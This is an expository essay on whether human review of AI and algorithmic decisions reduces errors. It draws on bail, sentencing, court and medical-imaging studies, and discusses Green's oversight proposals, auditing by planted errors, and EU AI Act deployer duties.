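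If the nurse had to approve each result to satisfy the strict rule, she would be like the bystander with the defibrillator, pressing a button on a judgment she can't assess. If the tenth patient died, his family could blame her. Her approval wouldn't satisfy the Italian wording anyway, because she isn't a doctor.

A better solution is an exception for cases in which no qualified person can assess the patient before the delay does harm. But a lack of qualified people usually results from staffing decisions, so this exception would reward a health ministry for not hiring radiologists. A radiologist in the capital could read the 1,000 X-rays over the internet. At two minutes each, that would take her about 33 hours, or most of a working week. The ministry may have decided that it can't spare her, or that the software is cheaper.

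Rule-makers could make the exception harder to abuse by requiring someone outside the ministry to confirm the shortage and by ending the exception after, say, two years unless the shortage persists. They could also require the clinic to send the radiologist a random 50 of the 800 all-clears each time, which would take her less than two hours to check. Because so few of the 800 are sick, she would seldom find the tenth patient, but over many rounds of screening she would notice if the software had started to miss more than it should.

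## Whether human review improves decisions

A radiologist who rereads a sample of the X-rays that software has read for a rural clinic can correct the software's mistakes, but she can also overrule it when it was right. Review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a machine gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *w* of its correct results. She reduces the number of errors only if:

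**c × e > w × (1 − e)**

If a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 50. If she also overturns 10 per cent of the 900 correct results, she adds 90 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 140. Her review reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than 50 of the correct results, or about 5.6 per cent.

The margin shrinks quickly as the machine improves:

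| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Correct results that a reviewer who catches half the errors can overturn before she does harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 300 | 150 of 700 (21.4%) |
| 10% | 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 5% | 50 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 1% | 10 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

A reviewer who always agrees with the machine corrects nothing and overturns nothing, so by this measure rubber-stamping is useless but harmless.

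The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. Suppose that each of the 50 errors the reviewer corrects is a missed cancer, and each of the 90 she adds is a needless second scan. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless scan, she prevents harm equal to that of 500 needless scans and causes harm equal to that of 90. Anyone who claims that review helps or hurts is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, how bad each kind of error is compared with the others.

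Researchers also need to know which results were errors. In medicine, a biopsy or a panel of specialists can usually show this. In bail cases, nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and much of the disagreement about judges and algorithms comes from the different ways researchers deal with it.

### Judges with an AI assistant

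Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran the first large trial of a language model in a national court system, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

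Courts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases. At the median exposure to these judges, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent above the district average. Appeals fell slightly, and judgments scored slightly better for writing quality although they contained more machine-written text.

This is good evidence that the assistant saved time, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. People appeal when they expect to win and can afford to try, and a fluent judgment may discourage a losing party even if it is wrong. JudgeGPT also never decided a case alone in the trial, so the results can't show whether the judges improved on its answers. The most useful finding for reviewers may be that trained judges used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who took the general course, and shifted towards summaries and polishing text, away from open-ended legal questions.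 A judge can check a summary against the case file much more easily than she can check a statement about the law.

### Judges with a risk score

Two American trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, the bail score that New Jersey's judges see. In both, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 9,855 first arrests from four Utah counties. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the score. In 52.7 per cent of cases decided without the score, the judge required cash bail although the score would have recommended release without bail. When the file included the score, this fell to 46.1 per cent.

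In Dane County, Wisconsin, the difference went the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests there in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 per cent of cases without seeing it, mostly because it was too harsh, and in about 25 per cent after seeing it. In both places, seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by about six percentage points, but judges still often disagreed with it.

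The Dane County decisions were pulled towards the score, but the error rate was about the same with the score as without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then missed court or was arrested again. They estimated that always following the recommendation would have given worse results, because many more people would have faced bail they didn't need. A language model they tried in the judge's place also did worse than the judge.

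The judge's apparent advantage comes partly from how strict the recommendation was. In the cases without the score, the recommendation was cash bail 36.5 per cent of the time, while the judge set it 25.2 per cent of the time. Most defendants don't miss court or reoffend, so a stricter rule will impose more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. A county could adjust the threshold for recommending bail without changing the score.

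Imai and colleagues raise a deeper problem with counting errors this way. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again if the court releases him without bail, but the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Some defendants will offend, or stay out of trouble, with or without bail. Bail prevents a crime by some of the rest, but it can also lead to one, for instance if a man loses his job while he raises the money. Two men may get the same score even though bail would stop only one of them from offending. A judge who releases the other hasn't necessarily made a mistake, although the usual count would record one.

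#### Would the algorithm do better alone?

The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms comes from an older study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases and simulated the results if it had chosen whom to jail. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. By "crime" they mostly mean missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

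The study addressed the selective labels problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The algorithm chose the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges had released and added them to those jailed, and the study compared the result with that of stricter judges. For the same reduction in crime, the algorithm needed to jail only 48.2 per cent as many additional people as the stricter judges did. Even in a worst case, in which every defendant whom judges had jailed would have offended if released, the algorithm cut crime by 14.4 per cent. Its advantage is therefore probably real if preventing missed court dates and crimes is all that matters.

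A simulation of this kind replaces the judge, but most courts let judges see a score and overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines what judges add when they have this discretion, using 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, including 12 per cent of those for release and 54 per cent of those for detention.

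A lenient judge will see more of her defendants misbehave than a strict one, even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many would have misbehaved if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. This removes the difference in strictness that complicates the Dane County result.

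On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, which means roughly 750 more people missed court or were arrested again over the period. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random. In the formula, *w* was too high for *c* for all but a few judges.

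The good judges and the rest had similar experience and politics. They also overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became more likely to jail low-risk people after a defendant in another case had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

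A court could not easily restrict overrides of the score to the judges who are good at them. Even with three and a half years of data, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify those judges reliably.

#### When a judge means to disagree

Some apparent errors are deliberate. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, where courts began to use a risk score in sentencing for nonviolent crimes in the early 2000s. A low score came with a recommendation to keep the offender out of prison or jail. To isolate the recommendation's effect, the study compared nearly identical offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

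The score changed sentences but didn't clearly reduce reoffending. Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to keep an offender out of prison or jail, and they seemed to use the score less over time. The main reason was that the score rated young people as riskier, because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The chance of prison or jail for offenders under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older offenders, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the score completely.

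A judge might give a risky 19-year-old a lenient sentence because someone that young seems less to blame, while someone who cares only about reoffending would count that sentence as a mistake. The published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) describes a trade-off: if judges followed the formula strictly, fewer people overall would go to prison, but young people would get harsher sentences. Whether that would be an improvement is a value judgment that can't be made with the formula.

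Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail the young affects bail, in which case Kleinberg and colleagues overestimated how often judges predict badly. But the law allows the judges Angelova and colleagues studied to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for different ages, races and charges. Reluctance to jail the young therefore probably doesn't explain those judges' record, but this evidence doesn't apply to sentencing, where the law gives judges several goals.

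Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In interviews, Virginia judges said they risk more by releasing someone who reoffends than by jailing someone who wouldn't have. A low risk score from a machine gives them some protection if a release goes wrong. Evidence from Kentucky hints that this matters. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges there changed their bail decisions when the state added a recommendation to the risk prediction, although the prediction stayed the same and they had no new information about the defendants.

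*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal risk scores, concludes that the scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to them. The modest effects are consistent with the trials, so judges' use of the scores gives little support to either the hopes or the fears about them.

#### Language models as judges

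Unlike a bail score, which makes one prediction, a language model can decide a whole appeal. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

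GPT-4o mostly followed precedent, and the defendant's character made little difference to it. The human judges did roughly the opposite. The comparison can't show who decides better, because people disagree about whether judges should apply rules strictly or use discretion and sometimes let sympathy count.

The two researchers followed this up in 2026 with *Silicon Formalism*, in which GPT-5 and 61 federal judges faced a question with a clearer legal answer, which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time and the judges about half the time. A narrow question with a known answer suits a language model well, so the result probably says little about a trial with conflicting witnesses. Posner himself doubts that language models will replace judges soon, according to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

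### Doctors who read images

Decisions are easier to check in medical imaging than in bail, because researchers can usually find out who was ill. The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women, whose final results came out in January 2026.

Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's assessment.

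*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an early analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with false alarms in 1.5 per cent of women in both groups. When all the women were included, the gap widened to 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do with AI.

Detecting more cancers can be a bad sign if many of them would never have caused harm. The final results therefore also cover interval cancers, which are found between two screenings and may have been missed at the first. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12 per cent drop could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI group would do no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without.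 Specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful.

The MASAI trial, often cited as proof that humans and AI work well together, shows that software can replace one of the two radiologists who read mammograms for most women. A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups and no group had the software alone, so the trial doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist corrected more of the software's errors than she added.

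In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues asked 180 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, now an old one, was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

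The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both opinions came from the same image. If a shadow on the X-ray misleads both the radiologist and the software, their agreement proves very little. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

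#### Automation bias

Radiologists can also trust software too much. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8 per cent right, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

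The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7 per cent of the correct ones. The machine was wrong in 12 of 40 suggestions, or 30 per cent, so by the formula it would make 300 errors in 1,000 such cases. These radiologists would remove about 137 of those errors and add about 124, leaving 287, slightly fewer than the machine would make alone. The inexperienced ones would remove about 59 and add about 142, raising the total to 383.

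These rates are too pessimistic for a good product. Choosing a neighbouring category counts as an error here, although it may not change the woman's treatment. The radiologists might also overturn fewer results if the software had a better record, but they might then catch fewer of its errors.

The radiologists in Dratsch's study relied on the AI's suggestions, while those in Agarwal's mostly discounted them. One likely reason is that Dratsch's participants had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which would persuade most people to trust the software. Such runs would be common in a hospital where the software is right 95 per cent of the time.

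Explaining an AI's answer doesn't reliably help the people reviewing it. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI they were right 73 per cent of the time. Using an AI that had been deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, which sometimes made the bias visible, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites further work in which explanations made doctors agree more with a suggested diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

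Training does not seem to be enough either. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them why they might need to ignore it. Half of them got advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors who got sound advice.

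### Doctors who use language models

Everett and colleagues tested several ways of working with a language model in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, which they released as a preprint in 2025 and published in 2026. Clinicians with ordinary reference tools scored 75 per cent on written diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82 per cent. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Using the AI improved clinicians' scores, but the last three figures didn't differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that adding a clinician improves on the AI alone.

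Two earlier trials with GPT-4, a model from 2023, were less favourable to combining doctors with AI. The first, by Goh and colleagues (2024), tested diagnosis. Its 50 doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The second (2025) tested treatment decisions. Its 92 doctors scored about 6.5 points higher with GPT-4, but they spent about two minutes longer on each case and did no better than GPT-4 alone.

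| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | About 16 points above doctors alone |
| Goh, treatment | Lowest | About 6.5 points higher | Similar to doctors with AI |
| Everett, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

Doctors did not improve on the model in any of these trials. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) summarizes the mixed results in its title. If hospitals want the most accurate diagnosis for a written case, the trials give them little reason to have a doctor change the model's answer.

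But a written case tests only part of a doctor's job, because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down clearly. In the first GPT-4 trial, researchers also wrote the prompts for the model that worked alone, and they were probably better at it than a typical doctor. A doctor has to question a patient who says he feels "a bit off" before there is anything to give the model, and none of these trials tested that.

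The best-known study with real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, which worked with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. The clinician saw the patient and typed notes as usual, while the model checked the notes in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red flagged a possible serious problem. The clinician could change the plan or ignore the warning.

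Independent doctors then reviewed a sample of the files and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they felt afterwards, but such a difference would be hard to detect because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. OpenAI's involvement and the use of written files to judge care are reasons for some caution.

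In the Penda clinics, a human made the decision and a machine reviewed it, the reverse of the usual roles. The formula still applies, with *e* as the clinician's error rate. The clinician also controls *w*, since she can dismiss a wrong warning in a few seconds. Dismissing a wrong warning may be much easier than finding a mistake in an answer that looks finished.

### What happens to the reviewer's skill

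The experiments so far tested reviewers who had learned their work without AI. If reviewers lose their skills by relying on AI, they will be able to catch a smaller share of its errors over time.

The clearest warning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?* ranks AI use in colonoscopy and mammography as having the strongest evidence of benefit in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when doctors at four Polish centres later worked without it.

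In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, so AI may not have caused the six-point drop. Patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from earlier patients or had a more hurried doctor. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. A six-point drop within three months would be alarming if AI caused it, so the study is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it is weak evidence about how large the effect is or whether it lasts.

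If reviewers do lose skill, their review is less likely to reduce errors. Suppose the reviewer of the machine with 10 per cent errors used to catch half of them and now catches 40 per cent. She can then overturn only 4.4 per cent of the machine's correct results, down from 5.6 per cent, before she adds more errors than she removes. She also has fewer chances to notice her decline, because the machine gets most cases right.

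### Why the results differ

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) compared results across fields from 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so all of the AI systems are old by now.

People working with AI usually did better than people alone, which explains why so many studies report that AI helps. But on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was largest when people had to make a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, tended to show gains.

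#### Who is more accurate

The strongest pattern in the meta-analysis is that the benefit of combining people and AI depended on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas weaker reviewers who disagree with it have to guess which of them is mistaken.

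The trials with GPT-4 fit this pattern, since the model outperformed doctors and they didn't improve on its results. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied fit it too. Dane County fits less well, because the judge there did better than the recommendation, but seeing it didn't improve the judge's decisions. A judge who rightly distrusts a recommendation and mostly ignores it gains little from seeing it.

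Human review is most likely to help when the model is mediocre, but hospitals and courts have the least reason to use a mediocre model. As models improve, there will be more decisions in which a human override is more likely to add an error than to remove one. This is a problem for a rule that humans must always decide. The newest models are far more capable than GPT-4, but no trial has yet measured whether review by doctors or judges improves their decisions.

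#### Whether the human knows something else

A reviewer who is less accurate overall can still improve the result if she has information that the machine lacks. The best bail judges seem to have done this by using what they knew about addiction and mental illness. In the radiology experiment, the patient's history, which the AI had never seen, helped when the AI's prediction did not.

Extra information doesn't always improve decisions, though. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city got the same reports, which included facts the algorithm ignored, and on balance those facts made most of the judges' decisions worse. An out-of-state address, for example, predicts misconduct poorly, but the weaker judges gave it a lot of weight. A reviewer therefore needs information that predicts the outcome and some idea of how much weight to give it.

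So a rule requiring review may work in one court and fail in another that uses the same software. The Utah judges saw only the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record they looked up. A machine could also have read nearly all of this. If the hearing is long enough, a judge who hears from the defendant and his lawyer could also learn that the defendant has just started addiction treatment.

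#### Who judges first

The human-first arrangement should make reviewers harder to mislead, and the benefit can be large when their errors are independent of the machine's. Suppose that a radiologist and the software each miss 20 per cent of cancers, independently of each other. A clinic that follows up every scan flagged by either one would miss only 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the radiologist simply copied the software. Real results will fall between these figures, because faint tumours are hard for both to detect.

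Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the two apart in this way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when both radiologists had considered it normal. This triple reading worked better than the usual double reading, but it also led to more discussions because more cases were flagged. If each reader raises a false alarm for 3 per cent of healthy women, two independent readers together raise one for almost 6 per cent, and someone has to review those cases.

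The experiments with language models give less support to having the human answer before seeing the AI's opinion. In Everett's trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did slightly better than those who answered first, though the difference may be due to chance. In both versions, the AI gave its own assessment and then showed where it and the clinician disagreed. That comparison may have mattered more than the order.

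Independence can also fail because the human influences the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) suggests in its title that a language model may adapt to what a doctor tells it. If she tells the model her suspected diagnosis and it agrees, she may think she has a second opinion when the model has mostly repeated hers. A person who judges first therefore has to withhold her answer until the AI has given its own. A judge's opinion can't affect a bail score because the score takes no input from the judge, but this separation is hard to maintain when discussing a case with a chatbot.

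## Enforcing the rule inside courts and hospitals

Human review can prevent errors in one court and add them in another, so a law that only requires review doesn't guarantee better decisions. Such a law can even make decisions worse if officials bought the software only because they were promised a human would check it.

This is the second half of Green's criticism of human oversight policies. In one of his examples, Detroit police arrested a Black man because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but he holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose the system.

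Even with better reviewers, officers would have pursued mostly innocent people. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. If officers caught 90 per cent of those and accepted all the right ones, they would still pursue about ten innocent people along with the four they wanted.

Reviewers also can't correct decisions made before the case reached them. Joseph's *Your AI did not remove human judgment. It just relocated it* gives the example of the MASAI breast cancer screening trial. Whoever chose the score at which a scan went to two radiologists decided how much attention each woman's scan would get, and no radiologist looking at a single scan could change that.

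### Justifying the system first

Green would make the institution prove its case in two stages before it uses the software. In the first, it writes a report on whether the software belongs in the decision at all. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green would ban those outright, calling the bans red lines. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is:

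| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trustworthy software** | Software mostly or entirely decides | Humans decide, with software only if research shows that it helps |
| **Untrustworthy software** | Humans decide, with software only if research shows that it helps | Humans decide alone |

An institution that wants people and software to work together must show by experiment that people decide better with the software and can oversee it. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory, then practitioners, and monitoring the results after launch. In the second stage of his proposal, the public or an elected body reviews the institution's report and can refuse to approve the software. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval in a public meeting before they use surveillance technology.

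Green's test is demanding. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge made about as many errors with the risk score as without it, so the court could not adopt the score under Green's test based on those results.

However, the burden of proof falls only on the software. A court doesn't have to justify relying on judges who get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong. If the software would get only 100 wrong, delaying it for a year of experiments means 100 avoidable errors for every 1,000 cases decided that year. Green replies in a footnote that institutions can improve in other ways while they do without an algorithm. This is true, but it doesn't help the people they misjudge in the meantime. Approval by elected politicians also suits a police department better than a court, because in a court it gives politicians some influence over how judges work.

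#### Is some oversight better than none?

The natural reply to Green, that a reviewer who catches only a few errors is still better than nobody, depends on whether the court would have used the software anyway. Suppose a court's judges get 150 of 1,000 cases wrong on their own and its software gets 200 wrong. A weak reviewer corrects 40 of the software's errors and adds none, leaving 160. If the court would have used the software without her, she has spared 40 people a wrong decision. If it would have kept its judges, and adopted the software only because someone would review it, ten more people get a wrong decision.

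Both sides can therefore be right, depending on what the court would have done without the reviewer. Green says simply removing human oversight is not the answer. But he thinks even perfect reviewers would do some harm by making unjust uses of AI look respectable, which is a reason to decide separately whether to allow those uses. For other uses, the court or hospital needs to know how good its reviewers are.

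### Checking the reviewers

A log is the easiest evidence to collect. The software records which parts of the file a doctor opened, when the AI's recommendation appeared on her screen and when she signed. An auditor can then find decisions that doctors signed without opening the file, a practice that former Cigna employees described. A doctor can get around the log by clicking through every page without reading it. The log can also make a careful doctor look careless, because it doesn't record what she learned at the bedside.

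A minimum review time keeps the "approve" button locked for, say, three minutes. This stops reviewers from signing cases in batches, but they can spend the time answering email, and a simple case may not need three minutes. A limit on the number of cases per shift is probably better, because an auditor can check it against the rota and it also constrains the manager who sets the pace. The manager can still try to get around the limit by reclassifying many cases as routine.

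**Recording a judgment first**, as in the human-first arrangement, lets an auditor see how far the AI influenced the reviewer. The software withholds its output until the judge has entered a provisional ruling and a reason. Green cites experiments in which prompting people to decide first improved their work with algorithms. A judge can avoid the effort by entering "release" every time and waiting for the score, but auditors can spot this because her provisional rulings would hardly vary with the facts. They are much less likely to notice if a clerk shows her the score on another screen before she rules.

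#### Override rates

Institutions tend to report how often staff override the software because the number is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose the software gets ten of 100 cases wrong. A doctor who overrides exactly those ten ends up with no errors, while one who overrides ten correct results ends up with 20. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent. A rate near zero is also ambiguous, since the software may be excellent or the doctor may have stopped checking its results.

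Treating a low override rate as proof of rubber-stamping also creates a bad incentive. Green notes that under European and British guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. A hospital worried about this could ask its staff for more overrides, and staff could easily comply by overriding the software in low-stakes cases. Green argues that if software needs frequent overrides to be safe, the institution should improve it or stop using it.

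Joseph, a paediatrician at a healthcare consultancy, calls the override rate an "attendance record". He proposes that hospitals sample the overrides, find out what happened to those patients and ask whether the doctors had enough time and context. This is sensible, but auditors also need to sample the cases in which doctors agreed with the AI, because those cases contain all the AI errors that doctors missed.

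The rate is still useful for comparisons. A sudden drop after a hospital cuts its staff is a reason to investigate. Another is when a court detains Black defendants against the software's advice more often than white defendants with the same score. Several studies cited by Green have found this pattern.

#### Planted errors

The most direct test is to deliberately give reviewers some wrong recommendations and count how many they correct. Dratsch and colleagues did this with radiologists in their mammogram experiment. An auditor would do it during ordinary work, without telling the reviewers which cases are tests.

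Suppose the auditor plants 200 errors in a hospital over six months and the doctors catch 60. The catch rate is 60/200, or 30 per cent. Because 200 cases are only a sample, the auditor also has to work out how far chance could have shifted the result:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.06**

The 95 per cent margin is about six percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 24 and 36 per cent. With 20 planted errors and six caught, the margin would be about 20 points and the result nearly useless. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so the real margin is wider if a few doctors handled most of them.

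The result describes the hospital and can't be used to rank its doctors. If 40 doctors share the 200 errors equally, each gets five. A doctor who usually catches 30 per cent of errors has about a 17 per cent chance of catching none of her five, so a hospital that disciplined every doctor who caught none would punish many average doctors for bad luck.

A catch rate of 30 per cent disproves a claim that doctors reliably catch the software's mistakes. The auditor also has to include recommendations known to be correct and count how many the doctors reject. If the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, doctors would catch 30 mistakes at that rate, and rejecting 30 of the 900 correct recommendations would cancel the whole benefit of the review.

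Hospitals can cheat by planting errors that nobody could miss, such as a pregnancy warning for a 70-year-old man. An outside auditor should choose the errors instead, preferably by copying mistakes the software has really made. Staff may still recognise the test cases because no such patient is on the ward, or warn each other that an audit is under way. Even honest reviewers become more alert if a quarter of their cases contain errors instead of the usual one in a hundred, so planted errors must be rare. At a rate of one in a hundred, a test with 200 planted errors needs 20,000 cases, which a large radiology department can supply but a small court can't.

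The auditor must also reveal each planted error before it affects anyone. This is feasible for an X-ray report, which the system can hold back briefly after the doctor signs. Planting a false score in a live bail hearing is hard to justify because it could send the defendant to jail. Courts would have to use closed cases in an exercise that the judges know about, and judges will probably catch more errors there than on a busy day in court.

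#### Complaints and lawsuits

Sometimes only the person affected can spot a mistake, such as a criminal record in the file that belongs to a cousin with the same name. Notice and a right of appeal bring such errors to light. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. An institution can make things worse by hiding the notice on page nine of a form, or by sending the appeal to a colleague who looks at the same score. It can then present the small number of appeals as a sign that people are satisfied. Auditors can test that claim by fully reviewing a random sample of cases in which no one appealed.

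Liability depends on someone finding the mistake, but it gives families a reason to look and lets courts demand the hospital's records. Hospitals can weaken it by settling in secret or by shifting the cost to the doctor who signed off on the decision. Green would limit the blame on staff if their leaders chose a flawed system without evidence that anyone could oversee it. A legislature could turn this into a rule that the hospital pays unless an outside audit has shown that its oversight works. Without such a rule, a hospital's lawyers may advise against any audit, because a finding that staff caught only 30 per cent of the system's errors would look terrible at trial.

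### What European law requires

The EU AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a court or hospital that deploys a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor it, and stop using it and alert the supplier and the regulator if it may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
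- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- inform people if the system makes or assists decisions about them, provided that the use is in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses
- cooperate with regulators.

Public bodies may not use such a system at all if they find that it is missing from the EU's database.

The article doesn't require deployers to test whether their reviewers catch mistakes, which Green considers essential. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, though a doctor with two minutes per case could argue that "support" includes time. The article forbids decisions based solely on a machine's output only when they are police decisions that rely on identifying people from recorded images.

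Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a defendant waits eight months in jail for his trial, the evidence of how the judge used the score may be gone before his lawyer asks for it. The article requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a court should keep its logs for longer than six months.

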